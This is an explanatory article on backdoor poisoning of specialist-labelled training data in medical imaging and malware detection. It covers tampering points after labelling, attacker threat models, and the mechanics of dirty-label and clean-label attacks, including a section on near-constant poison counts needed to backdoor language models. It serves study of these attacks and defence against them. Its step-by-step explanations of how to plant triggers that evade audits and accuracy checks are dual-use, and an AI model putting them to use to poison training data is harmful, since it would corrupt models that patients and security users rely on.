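# Backdoors in specialist-labelled datasets: medical imaging and malware detection

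## How specialist-labelled datasets are made and where they can be altered

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that makes the model return an answer an attacker chose beforehand when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model behaves normally. An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering some of the model's training examples, without changing the model directly.

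Models for medicine and computer security often learn from examples that only specialists can label. A radiologist decides whether a chest X-ray shows a nodule, a pathologist whether a tissue slide shows a tumour, and a malware analyst whether a program is malicious. Other people then export, store, copy and shrink the files before training a model on them. Post-labelling tampering is any unauthorised change to the records or labels after the specialists have finished and before training begins. The opportunity for it depends on the details of how the files are handled.

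### From the scanner to the training run

VinDr-CXR, a public set of 18,000 chest X-rays from two large hospitals in Vietnam, is a good example because its builders described almost every step. Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2020) explain in *VinDr-CXR* that each image began as a DICOM file, the standard medical format, which stores the picture with tags such as the patient's name and the date. A script removed the identifying tags, another program removed any text from the picture itself, and people checked the results by eye before sending the images out of the hospitals. Some of the pixels had therefore been changed to protect patients' privacy before any radiologist labelled the images.

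Seventeen radiologists then read the images remotely through a web-based labelling tool. Three of them read each of the 15,000 training images, independently and without clinical information about the patient. Each of the 3,000 test images also had three independent readings, after which two more experienced radiologists reviewed the answers and settled the disagreements. Other teams use a vote instead. For the test set of CheXpert, a large chest X-ray collection from Stanford, the reference answer was the majority vote of five radiologists, according to *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (2021).

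Nobody resolved the three readers' disagreements in VinDr-CXR's training portion. The public label file contains all of their answers, so whoever trains a model has to combine them, and the model learns from labels produced by that developer's script.

After the radiologists had read the images, the team exported the labels and rearranged them into CSV files, which are plain-text tables. The images are stored separately in folders, and an image ID links each one to its labels. The team derived each ID from a serial number in the DICOM tags, not from the picture, so if someone retouches the picture and keeps the ID, it is still matched to the radiologists' labels.

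The central weakness of specialist-labelled datasets is that a label records only what a specialist saw on a screen. It is not evidence about the file later used for training unless a separate record, such as a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes), links the two.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the steps but not the account permissions. The table below lists who would ordinarily need or hold write access at each step in this kind of pipeline.

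| Step after labelling | What happens | Who can write to the files |
|---|---|---|
| Export | A script turns the labelling tool's output into tables | Administrators of the labelling server; the engineer who runs the script |
| Storage | Images and tables wait on the team's own or rented servers | The data team; system administrators |
| Publication | The team uploads the set to a repository | Holders of the uploading account; repository staff |
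| Copying | Someone posts a converted or reduced version elsewhere | Whoever makes the copy |
| Transfer | A developer downloads one of the versions | The developer's data engineers and administrators |
| Preparation | A script resizes images and merges the readers' answers | Anyone who can edit the script or its saved output |
| Training | A program reads the prepared files | Anyone with write access to the training storage |

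No radiologist appears in the right-hand column. An intruder who steals one of these people's accounts has the same powers as its owner.

Resizing can make an image no longer match its label, even if nobody has altered the stored file since it was checked. The median VinDr-CXR training image measures 2,788 by 2,446 pixels, while many common image models take 224 by 224, less than 1% as many. In *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) exploited this step with images that look like one thing at full size and another after standard resizing. A person could therefore check the stored image and agree with its label without seeing the version the model learns from.

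### Copies of copies

Many developers never use the original release. VinDr-CXR has a slightly modified version on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions and shared data. CheXpert comes in a 440 GB version and an 11 GB version with images of roughly 390 by 320 pixels, according to *SHAMSUL* (2023), a study of chest X-ray models. Unofficial copies are harder to trace than these official versions. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024) examined how 30 heavily cited datasets, ten of them medical, circulate on Kaggle and Hugging Face, another sharing platform. It found duplicates, missing metadata and a lack of stable identifiers. Corrections to the originals are often informal too. For example, errors and updated labels in one well-known lung scan collection are marked in red type on its website.

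Developers also merge older datasets into larger ones. *Dataset Collections* (Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 565,000 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets and found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs, involving 65,000 images. Some scans had passed through two or three collections in a row. Of the twelve earlier collections it lists, ten had only limited documentation of where their data came from, and the other two relied on file names. Developers reuse labels too. *AMPLIFAI* (2026), a liver CT dataset, took 590 cases from four public sets and used the existing lesion outlines as starting points for its own annotators.

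None of this is evidence of tampering. Kirchhoff and colleagues worry mainly about duplicates that leak from training data into test data and inflate the scores. But an altered image would spread in the same way, and without a provenance record (where each item came from, who labelled it and every change since), a developer who found two differing copies would have trouble telling which was right. Some datasets lack even a reliable mapping between samples and annotations. *Solve the Missing First Step* (2026) screened about 220 medical datasets and excluded those with this problem.

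### The same path for a suspicious program

A suspicious file takes a similar route, but usually no analyst looks at it during labelling. *Maat* (2020), a study of malware labelling, explains that manual analysis cannot keep up with new malware. Dataset builders instead pool the results from VirusTotal, a service that scans each submitted file with dozens of antivirus engines.

Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, built a dataset of about 3.2 million files. They collected files on the day they were first submitted to VirusTotal and looked up the results again at least 90 days later, to give the antivirus engines time to learn to detect new malware. A file counted as malicious if at least five engines with no known relationship to each other flagged it, and as benign if no engine flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after submission. They discarded the files in between, which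 are the hard cases that a security company can give to its analysts.

VirusTotal gives no overall verdict, so someone has to choose how many engines must flag a file before it is labelled malware. *MH-1M* (2025), a dataset of Android apps, recommends a threshold of four detections, and labels that require eight are also available. An app flagged by five engines is malware under the first rule but not the second. Changing one number in a labelling script can therefore relabel every file whose count falls between the old and new thresholds, with no specialist's opinion on record to contradict the change.

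EMBER2024's public release contains a record of each labelled file instead of the program itself. The record includes the file's hashes, its label and measured properties such as section sizes and text patterns, which are converted into a row of up to 2,568 numbers for training. The hash identifies the original program, but it can't be used to check whether the row has been altered. Nobody can tell that a row is wrong by looking at it, whereas a radiologist might spot a problem in an X-ray. A user with access to VirusTotal can check the row by downloading the program and computing the numbers again.

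Labels are harder to check in this way, because a label can stop matching VirusTotal's results without any tampering. Raff and Nicholas (2020) point out in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* that antivirus engines sometimes stop detecting old malware.

### Why nobody labels the data twice

Expert analysis takes time, and malware is the extreme case. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, cite an estimate that an expert can take around 10 hours to characterise one malicious file. Raff and Nicholas trace the figure to a 2013 paper and add a later survey in which experienced analysts reported anything from hours to weeks. The estimate covers working out what a file does, which is more than deciding whether it is malicious or benign. Still, at 10 hours each, characterising the 1.6 million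 malicious files in EMBER2024's training and test sets would take one expert about 8,000 years, working 2,000 hours a year.

Nguyen and colleagues give no comparable time per X-ray, but their dataset required 60,000 readings and reviews, three for each of 15,000 images and five for each of 3,000. Divided among 17 radiologists, that is about 3,500 each on average. If each reading or review took one minute, an assumption made only for scale, the total would be 1,000 hours of specialist time. An X-ray surely takes far less time to label than a program, but several specialists have to look at it.

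Costs like these encourage outsourcing. Wang and colleagues describe model builders who hand data collection or labelling to third parties, and *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how outsourced and automated curation exposes training data to attack. In medical imaging, the annotators may be clinicians, PhD students or paid staff at technology companies, according to Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues. Software also does some of the labelling. CheXpert's training labels came from a program that searched radiologists' written reports for phrases. *AI generated annotations for Breast, Brain, Liver, Lungs and Prostate cancer collections* (2024) reports that an AI system drew the outlines for a set of cancer scans from the US National Cancer Institute, and that reviewers corrected only about 10% of the outlines.

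Once a dataset has been labelled, there is little willingness to pay specialists again. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) checked the labels of two large public X-ray sets. A radiologist reviewed around 700 of more than 152,000 images, under half of one percent. The audit was useful for judging label quality, but a sample of that size could easily miss a small group of altered files. Privacy rules also make it harder to trace images to their source. VinDr-CXR's builders removed the patient details that would lead back to the hospital archive, and its licence forbids users to try to identify patients or hospitals. A developer who doubts an image can therefore compare it with the published release, but not with the original scan.

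### A worked example: 100 altered images in 10,000

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 2,000 show a nodule. An attacker wants a model trained on them to miss nodules when an image contains a trigger, in this case a small pale square in one corner. The target class, the answer the attacker wants the model to give, is "no nodule". The attacker adds the square to 100 of the nodule images and changes their labels to "no nodule".

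The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered, which is 1% here. The rate is 5% if it is calculated against the nodule images alone, so a quoted rate is hard to interpret without knowing which images were counted in the total.

During training, the model learns to recognise nodules from the thousands of unaltered images, and learns from the 100 altered ones that the square means "no nodule", whatever else the image shows. The developer then tests the model on 1,000 new images, 200 with a nodule and 800 without. The invented results below compare this model with one trained on the unaltered data.

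| | Unaltered data | Altered data |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on 1,000 images without the trigger | 930 | 928 |
| Clean accuracy | 93.0% | 92.8% |
| Nodule images with the trigger that the model calls "no nodule" | 30 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Attack success rate | 15% | 95% |

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to that class. Gao and colleagues instead define the rate over all triggered test inputs, which could make even the harmless model look compromised. If it labels 30 nodule images and 760 of the other images "no nodule", it scores 79%.

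An ordinary test shows a developer only the clean accuracy, because the test images do not contain the square and so never trigger the hidden rule. With 1,000 test images, the standard error on a score of 93% is about 0.8 percentage points, so a gap of 0.2 points is too small to distinguish from chance. Cruder poisoning, which aims to make a model worse in general, lowers the score enough for the developer to notice.

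Setting aside a tenth of the original 10,000 images for testing may not reveal the backdoor either. About ten of those images will carry the square and a false label. The model will classify them as "no nodule", which matches the false label, so the scoring program will count them as correct.

### Four ways to change the data

Adding the square and changing the label is dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters inputs and changes their labels to the target class. This teaches the model the rule directly, but it leaves 100 visible nodules labelled "no nodule", which a specialist who reopened those images could notice.

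The attacker could instead alter only the inputs, by adding the square to 100 images that really show no nodule and leaving the label table alone. This is clean-label poisoning, because every label still looks correct to a human reader. The poisoning rate is still 1% of the whole set, or 1.25% of the "no nodule" class. Write access to the image folder is enough for this attack. It is also enough for a cruder one, replacing a healthy patient's picture with a nodule image under the same ID. That also alters only an input, but it makes the label false, so it is not clean-label poisoning.

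In label-only poisoning, the attacker changes labels but leaves every input untouched. The attacker needs access to the label table, but doesn't need to open any images if other information shows which ones to pick. The trigger must therefore be something that some images already contain, such as a particular kind of marker or implant. In a dataset like VinDr-CXR, which lists three readers' labels separately, the attacker must edit two of the three to flip a unanimous label under majority vote. If the table holds a single agreed label, one edit is enough.

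Finally, the attacker can leave all 10,000 records alone and add 100 new ones, for a poisoning rate of just under 1% of the enlarged set. With medical images, this normally requires write access to both the folder and the table. With malware, it may require no access, because outsiders can submit files to the services that feed the datasets, and researchers have exploited this route in experiments. Files submitted this way are labelled after they arrive, so they don't strictly count as post-labelling tampering, though records added after labelling do. A developer who checks the original records against an earlier copy will find them all unchanged, and can detect the added ones only by counting the records or comparing the set with a list of what it should contain.

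## Threat analyses: who could alter the data and what they would need

A threat analysis identifies who could attack a system, what access they would need and what their motives might be, without attacking a real system. It can show that an attack is possible, but incident records are needed to establish whether anyone has carried it out, and experiments to measure how well it would work.

### Six points of entry

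In 2020, Gao and colleagues sorted backdoor attacks into six categories by where the attacker gets in. Three of them do not alter the labelled data. In code poisoning, the attacker hides malicious code in software that developers use for training. In a pretrained attack, the attacker publishes a model that already contains a backdoor, and others adapt it to their own tasks. In a post-deployment attack, the attacker changes the finished model while it is running, for example by flipping bits in the computer's memory.

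The other three can involve labelled data. With outsourcing, a developer hands the data to a company that trains the model, and a dishonest company can change the inputs, the labels and the training itself. In collaborative learning, several organisations train one model together without showing each other their records, so any of them can alter its own share. In data collection, developers gather training data from sources they don't control, such as public datasets and volunteers' contributions.

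Gao and colleagues describe the data-collection attacker as having no inside access or control over training, and needing to get altered examples past human inspection. This fits a stranger who contributes an image before a specialist labels it, but not a data engineer who edits the image folder and label table after the radiologists have finished. The engineer has more power than the stranger, because the engineer can change labels and nobody is due to look at the images again, but less than a dishonest training company, which can also change the training procedure.

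Post-labelling tampering therefore falls between outsourcing and data collection in the control it gives an attacker. Experiments may overstate what the engineer could do if they let the attacker control training, or understate it if they forbid label changes.

### Four attackers

Three analyses suggest who such a person might be. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey), reviewed 101 articles on attacks on healthcare AI and defences against them, and listed who might carry out the attacks. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, went through the development of an AI system step by step for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, focused on insiders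 and data suppliers. The table draws on all three, although the vendor employee's motives are a guess.

| Attacker | Access to labelled data | Knowledge | Possible motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or laboratory insider | Adds or edits records as part of the job | The patients, the equipment and roughly what kind of model is planned | Fraud, sabotage, harm to a group of patients |
| Annotation vendor's employee | Can change labels, and perhaps files, before delivery | The labelling rules, but perhaps not the model | A bribe or a grudge |
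| Intruder in the storage system | Whatever the malware or stolen account can write to | Possibly nothing about the model | Extortion, disruption, payment by someone else |
| One of several data suppliers | Full control of its own records and none of the others' | What the joint model is for | Advantage over a rival |

Abtahi and colleagues treat routine insider access as the main threat. Their insiders include radiology technicians, pathology staff, clinical data analysts and research coordinators, who can insert samples but can't reach the training code or the deployed system. Chang and colleagues assume clinicians have much less access, because a doctor or nurse can usually only submit inputs to a finished model and see its answers. Both can be right, since a research coordinator who assembles a dataset can do things that a ward nurse can't. Chang and colleagues suggest insurance fraud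 as a motive and cite a US case in which prosecutors charged 193 defendants, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over $1.6 billion in losses. The case is a reason to take the motive seriously, but it isn't evidence that anyone has tampered with training data for money.

For outside annotators, Berghoff and colleagues recommend checking the reliability of the people who label by hand, examining automated labelling routines, and inspecting random samples of externally labelled data. An annotator who deliberately enters a wrong label and a colleague who later makes the same change in the finished export produce the same label table. Random inspection could catch either, but would do little against clean-label poisoning.

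Chang and colleagues assume a criminal who doesn't know the model's design but controls part of the training and test data, for instance by planting a virus in the storage system. To show that this is plausible, they cite known weaknesses in hospital image archives and hospitals that still run Windows XP or unpatched servers. Their test on heart recordings measures what an intruder could do once inside. They didn't build or plant a virus, so the test doesn't show how hard it is to get in.

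A backdoor attack requires altering the training set and later getting the trigger into the input that the attacker wants misjudged. A malware author can easily add the trigger because they build the file that the model will examine. In a hospital, an attacker would have to alter the chosen patient's scan, get an object into the image, or pick a trigger that some patients already carry, such as an implant. An intruder who loses access after the training data is copied may leave a backdoor that nobody can use.

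A data supplier can alter the data without breaking into anything. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of 50 institutions that each contribute 20,000 records, one of which includes 250 altered ones. The altered records make up 0.025% of the pooled set but 1.25% of that supplier's own records, so checking each supplier separately is much more likely to detect a problem than checking the whole pool. In collaborative learning, the organiser can't look at the records, so it can't run this check.

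These attackers may also work together. Chang and colleagues observe that outside organisations such as insurers may have the strongest financial motive but very little access, so they are likely to need a partner with access.

### Eight scenarios for healthcare

Abtahi and colleagues published their analysis in the medical informatics journal JMIR in January 2026. They drew on 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and used them to construct eight hypothetical attacks, three of which can involve medical images:

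- An insider with access to a hospital's image archive adds 250 to 300 altered images to a training set of a million, so that a pneumonia detector misses the disease in certain demographic groups.
- One of 20 to 50 institutions that are jointly training a pathology model corrupts it, so that it misclassifies rare cancers.
- Someone at a vendor slips 1,000 to 2,000 altered samples into the training of a general medical model, which 50 to 200 institutions then adapt.

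The other five concern a language model that advises clinicians, an operating-room scheduler, organ allocation, crisis triage, and a scheme in which 200 to 500 recruits pose as patients and recite scripted histories to an AI note-taker.

The paper presents its scenarios as projections, not documented incidents, and gives a confidence rating for each. None is rated high, which would require direct support from studies relevant to healthcare. Five, including all three image scenarios, are rated medium, meaning the support comes from analogous studies in related fields. The remaining three are rated low.

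Their estimates of how long an attack would go unnoticed are less certain than the abstract's "6 to 12 months" suggests. They range from 3 to 6 months for the scheduler to 3 to 5 years for organ allocation, and the authors say they reached these figures by expert judgement. Measuring the delay would require a real attack with known start and discovery dates, which the scenarios don't provide. The delay also depends on how the attacker uses the backdoor. If a model fails a whole demographic group, the harm may eventually appear in health statistics, but a trigger used on three patients might never do so.

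Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law can make coordinated attacks harder to detect. To spot one, an investigator may have to compare records across many patients and hospitals. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and the EU's GDPR restrict such comparisons, and the evidence that would justify a comparison may be obtainable only by making it. But they also note that both laws permit processing for healthcare operations and legitimate security purposes, and they describe the obstacles as "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers".

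The argument is strongest for the fake patients, because each record is an accurate note of a real appointment and only the pattern across patients is suspicious. It is much weaker for tampering after labelling, because a developer who has a hash of a file from the day it was labelled can check the file against it without comparing patients.

### Comparing several models' answers

The paper's main proposed defence is MEDLEY, which Abtahi and Seoane had described with another colleague in 2025. A hospital runs several different models on the same case and records where their answers differ instead of merging them. It first measures how often the models disagree in normal use, then looks for unusual changes, such as a sudden rise in disagreement about one group of patients. For the pneumonia scenario, the hospital would compare the current model with its two previous versions and with other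 vendors' models, and radiologists would review cases where the current version's answer differed from those of the earlier versions.

The authors label all of these configurations "unvalidated" and list what is still unknown, including the computing power required, the number of alerts and the false-alarm rate.

The comparison is also doubtful because it works only if some of the models lack the backdoor. Abtahi and colleagues argue that an attacker who poisons one dataset will affect only some of the models, but medical datasets are widely copied and merged, so different vendors may have trained on the same altered images. Comparing a model with its earlier versions does not help either if the tampering came before all of them.

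The other difficulty is that a careful attacker rarely uses the trigger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital reads 10,000 X-rays a month and its models normally disagree on 4% of them, or 400. Chance would typically move that total by about 20. Ten triggered images would raise it to 410, which would be indistinguishable from an ordinary month. A radiologist who reviewed those ten cases might still notice the errors, but would also have to review the other 400. The method looks better suited to detecting backdoors that affect a whole group of patients than those that affect a few chosen people.

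### Do a few hundred samples suffice at any size?

Abtahi and colleagues claim that 100 to 500 altered samples can plant a backdoor regardless of the dataset's size, typically with an attack success rate of at least 60%. If that is true, adding clean data doesn't weaken the attack. The vendor scenario is slightly at odds with this claim, since it allows for up to 2,000 samples.

The best support comes from experiments on language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor both the smallest and the largest model, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much data, as Davies and Gal (2025)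 note in a summary of the joint work under the same title. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task.

This is direct evidence because the experiment varied the amount of clean data and the number of documents needed barely changed. However, Anthropic, the AI company that collaborated on the study, describes the result as applying to its experimental setup, with simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours. Abtahi and colleagues say the finding needs further testing on models above 100 billion parameters.

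The evidence for image classifiers is weaker. Abtahi and colleagues state that roughly 200 to 400 altered images suffice in a set of 10,000 or a million, citing a 2019 journal article. An earlier version of that article, *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), describes experiments on handwritten digits and on 8,612 images of traffic signs. Gu and colleagues varied the share of altered digit images but not the size of the dataset, and reported that the attack succeeded even when altered images made up 10% of the training set. The standard digit collection has 60,000 training images, so 10% is thousands. Their attacker also ran the training and sometimes adjusted its settings to make the attack work, which someone who only edits data can't do. The 2017 experiments therefore don't support the figure of 200 to 400 or the claim that dataset size is irrelevant.

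Abtahi and colleagues also offer the explanation that 250 altered samples give a model 750 to 1,250 exposures to the trigger if it goes through its training data three to five times. The multiplication is correct, but it leaves out the clean examples, so it doesn't show whether they dilute the effect of the altered ones.

Extra clean data would probably offer little protection if the trigger never occurs naturally, because no number of clean images would contradict the hidden rule. To ensure this in their experiment with digit images, Gu and colleagues checked that the corner where they placed the trigger was always dark in unaltered images.

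The same reasoning counts against the pneumonia scenario, because a result obtained with a rare trigger can't be applied to a common one. The trigger here is membership of a demographic group, and a million-image training set would probably contain thousands of correctly labelled pneumonia cases from that group. Each case trains the model to do the opposite of what the attacker wants, so 250 to 300 altered images look far too few.

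The number 250 is also unlikely to carry over unchanged from text to images. A document can contain hundreds of words of altered text, while an altered X-ray is a single example with a single label. Developers also tend to run image classifiers through the same data many more times than language models, so each altered image is repeated more often. A direct test would train one kind of image classifier on sets of 10,000, 100,000 and a million images, with the same number of altered images in each, and check whether the attack success rate falls. Testing different poisoning rates on a single dataset, as Chang and colleagues did with heart recordings, can't separate the effect of the number of altered examples from that of their share of the dataset.

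Whether an attack on a million-record dataset needs 250 altered records or 25,000 matters more for some attackers than for others. A supplier who contributes 20,000 records can hide 250 altered ones among them but can't supply 25,000. Someone with write access to the whole dataset can alter 25,000 with a script almost as easily as 250, but is more likely to be caught. If a specialist checked 700 records at random, the sample would contain about 17 altered records in the larger attack and probably none in the smaller one.

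The dispute matters much less for smaller medical datasets. VinDr-CXR has 15,000 training images, so 100 to 500 altered images would already be 0.7% to 3.3% of the set.

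## Why a model can learn a trigger when every label is correct

The number of altered images an attacker needs depends heavily on which images they alter. Training changes a model in proportion to its errors, so an image the model already classifies correctly and confidently has almost no effect on training. False labels make a backdoor easy to plant because they create large errors. An attacker who leaves the labels alone needs another source of large errors.

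Researchers learned most of this from experiments on small pictures of birds, trucks, faces and road signs, where training takes little compute and anyone can check a label.

### False labels, and how a second reading exposes them

Gu and colleagues established the dirty-label method in their 2017 BadNets paper. They added a single bright pixel to one corner of copies of handwritten digits as a trigger, and gave each copy the label the attacker wanted. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The models gave the false answer for at least 99.9% of triggered digits, and their error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

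In the traffic-sign experiments, the trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. The models classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on images without a trigger was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a model trained on unaltered data. But with the bomb trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a developer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

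In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) repeated the attack with an attacker who could supply data but not run the training. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, split equally into ten classes such as birds and trucks. About 75 pictures with the trigger and a false label, 0.15% of the training set, were enough to create a very effective backdoor.

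However, the false labels remain in the dataset, so a second reading can find them. If a radiologist reread a random 700 of the 10,000 chest X-rays in the earlier example, the sample would contain about seven of the 100 mislabelled ones, and the chance of it containing none would be less than one in 1,000. The radiologist would still have to notice the wrong labels and suspect that they were more than ordinary mistakes.

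Turner and colleagues tried a less demanding check. They trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them altered, by how poorly each label fitted its image. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the altered images, several of them obviously mislabelled. A random 300 would usually include one or none.

### Why easy images hardly matter

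The simplest way to avoid false labels is to add the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. Turner and colleagues tried this, and it mostly failed. Even when they altered 1,250 images, a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

A model with just two features shows why. Let d measure how strongly a chest X-ray suggests a nodule, and let t be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. The model combines them into a score,

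z = b + a·d + w·t

and converts the score into a probability that the image shows no nodule,

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This is logistic regression, and training finds the values of b, a and w. The weight a becomes negative because signs of a nodule should lower p. The trigger's weight, w, starts at zero, and the attacker wants it to become large.

Let y be 1 for an image labelled "no nodule" and 0 for an image labelled "nodule". The usual penalty for a wrong prediction is −ln p in the first case and −ln(1 − p) in the second. The slope of this penalty with respect to w is (p − y)·t, and training moves w in the opposite direction. The total pull on the trigger's weight is therefore

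pull = sum of (y − p)·t over all training images

An image without the trigger has t = 0, so it adds nothing to the pull on the trigger's weight. In a clean-label attack, every image with the trigger has y = 1, so it adds 1 − p, the model's prediction error on that image.

| 100 images with the trigger | p before the model has learned the trigger | Error per image | Total pull |
|---|---|---|---|
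| Clearly healthy, correct label | 0.98 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Healthy but hard to classify, correct label | 0.55 | 0.45 | 45 |
| Clear nodule, false label | 0.05 | 0.95 | 95 |

The attacker alters 100 images in each row, but the hard images pull the model toward learning the trigger more than 22 times as strongly as the easy images, and nearly half as strongly as images with false labels.

The difference grows during training, because the errors shrink as w rises. For the backdoor to work, w must reach about 3 to outweigh the evidence of a clear nodule in an image that starts at p = 0.05. With the other weights fixed and small training steps, the time to reach a weight w is proportional to w + eˢ(eʷ − 1), where s is the triggered images' starting score. Reaching the required weight would take about 36 times as much training with the clearly healthy images as with the hard ones. It would eventually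 happen, since no triggered image has the opposite label to lower w, but real training stops at some point and often penalises large weights.

At the start of training, every image has a p of about 0.5, so even easy images affect the trigger's weight. This effect soon fades because thousands of other images train the disease feature at the same time, and the model can then classify the easy images from that feature alone. The errors on hard images remain because the disease feature isn't enough to classify them.

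A neural network has no ready-made feature for the trigger, so it has to learn one from the pixels. Gu and colleagues found that their traffic-sign model had done this, with groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present.

### Making images harder to classify

Turner and colleagues used this idea to make clean-label poisoning work. They altered pictures in the target class to make them harder for a model to classify, while keeping the labels correct to a human viewer, and then added the trigger. One method used an image generator to blend each picture slightly towards another class. The other, which was more effective, made small changes calculated to make a separate model misclassify the picture. With 75 altered pictures (1.5% of the target class and 0.15% of the whole set), the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half the classes.

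Clean accuracy did not visibly change, staying at 92% when training included random flips and crops of the pictures (a common practice called data augmentation) and at 87% when it didn't. But when the researchers altered every picture in the target class, the model relied entirely on the trigger to recognise that class and failed on ordinary members of it.

They also tested the explanation directly by measuring the model's error on the altered pictures with the trigger removed. The error stayed high throughout training, even though with the trigger present it was as low as for ordinary pictures or lower. The model was therefore using the trigger to classify these pictures and had not learned to recognise them any other way.

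Making images harder to classify does not always strengthen the attack. When the researchers added random noise, a little strengthened the attack but a lot weakened it. In the two-feature model, an image almost erased by noise has a score near zero, so a small trigger weight is enough to classify it. That weight is too small to override a clear nodule later. An image that still contains misleading evidence starts with a negative score, so training raises the trigger weight further.

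A fainter trigger required more altered pictures. It failed with 75 but worked with 300, or 6% of the class. The attacker can also use a faint trigger in the training data, where a person inspecting the pictures would see only that version, and a full-strength one afterwards. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength version succeeded almost every time.

Ordinary data augmentation is not a reliable defence. Random flips and crops made a trigger in one corner almost useless, but when the researchers redesigned the trigger to survive those changes, the attack worked better with augmentation than without it. They suspect that augmentation makes the task harder and so leaves larger errors for the trigger to reduce.

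*HaS-Nets* (2020), a paper on defences, repeated the image-generator version of the attack with a quarter of the target class altered. Without the defence, the attack success rate was 93% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. This supports the basic finding, but the poisoning rate was much higher than in Turner and colleagues' attack, which used 75 poisoned pictures.

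### A trigger that resembles the target class

*NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) needed far fewer altered images because it changed the trigger instead of making the pictures harder to classify. Turner and colleagues had used an arbitrary pattern as the trigger. Zeng and colleagues computed a faint pattern that made a model more confident that a picture belonged to the target class, then added it to a few pictures from that class.

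They compared the result with older attacks at the same poisoning rates. PubFig contains photographs of 83 public figures, and Tiny-ImageNet contains images from 200 classes.

| | CIFAR-10 | PubFig | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered training images | 25 of 50,000 | 3 of 12,454 | 50 of 100,000 |
| Share of the whole set | 0.05% | 0.024% | 0.05% |
| Clean accuracy, unaltered data | 95.6% | 93.6% | 64.8% |
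| Clean accuracy, Narcissus | 95.2% | 93.3% | 64.7% |
| Attack success rate, Narcissus | 97.4% | 99.9% | 85.8% |
| Attack success rate, BadNets with false labels | 88.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Attack success rate, BadNets with correct labels | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Attack success rate, Turner and colleagues' method | 3.2% | 0.2% | 1.7% |

The two BadNets rows for CIFAR-10 are the best-controlled test of the argument about errors. They use the same trigger and the same number of altered pictures, and differ only in the source of the pictures and their labels. Yet the attack success rate falls from 88.1% to 2.6%. The poor result for Turner and colleagues' method is unsurprising, because Zeng and colleagues ran it with 25 pictures and a faint trigger, and a faint trigger had already failed with 75 pictures in the original paper.

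Narcissus requires a slight change to the two-feature model, because its trigger makes the altered pictures easier to classify, so training on them should increase the trigger's weight less. The trigger probably still works because it overlaps with what the target class already looks like, rather than being a separate feature. This makes t slightly above zero for thousands of unaltered pictures, all of which help to train the trigger's weight. The altered pictures probably still matter a great deal, since Zeng and colleagues list an attack success rate of only 0.4% for a model trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 data, although they don't specify which trigger that figure refers to.

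The attacker in this experiment also knew less than Turner and colleagues' methods require. Those methods need pictures from other classes, while Zeng and colleagues used only examples of the target class and public pictures of a broadly similar kind. A hospital or company that supplies one part of a dataset could have both.

Some of the numbers make the attack look better than it is. The 50 altered pictures in Tiny-ImageNet are 0.05% of the dataset but about 10% of the target class, which has around 500 pictures. The researchers also strengthened the trigger at test time, and this comparison used only one target class per dataset. Turner and colleagues' results varied a lot between classes, so the success rates might be lower for other target classes.

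### Choosing images that are already hard

An attacker may not need to make any image harder to classify, since most classes already contain some unusual images. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues, 2024) studies a malicious supplier who provides all the images for one class and can't see the other classes or the model. The supplier uses a public image model to find the images least like the rest of the class, and adds the trigger to those.

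On CIFAR-10, the researchers altered 5% of one class, which is 0.5% of the whole set. The attack success rate was 30.8% when they put a BadNets trigger on randomly chosen pictures and 90.0% when they put it on the unusual pictures. Choosing unusual pictures also raised the success rate of a faint wave pattern spread over the whole picture, from 50.3% to 81.7%. Clean accuracy stayed above 94%, even when they altered 20% of the class.

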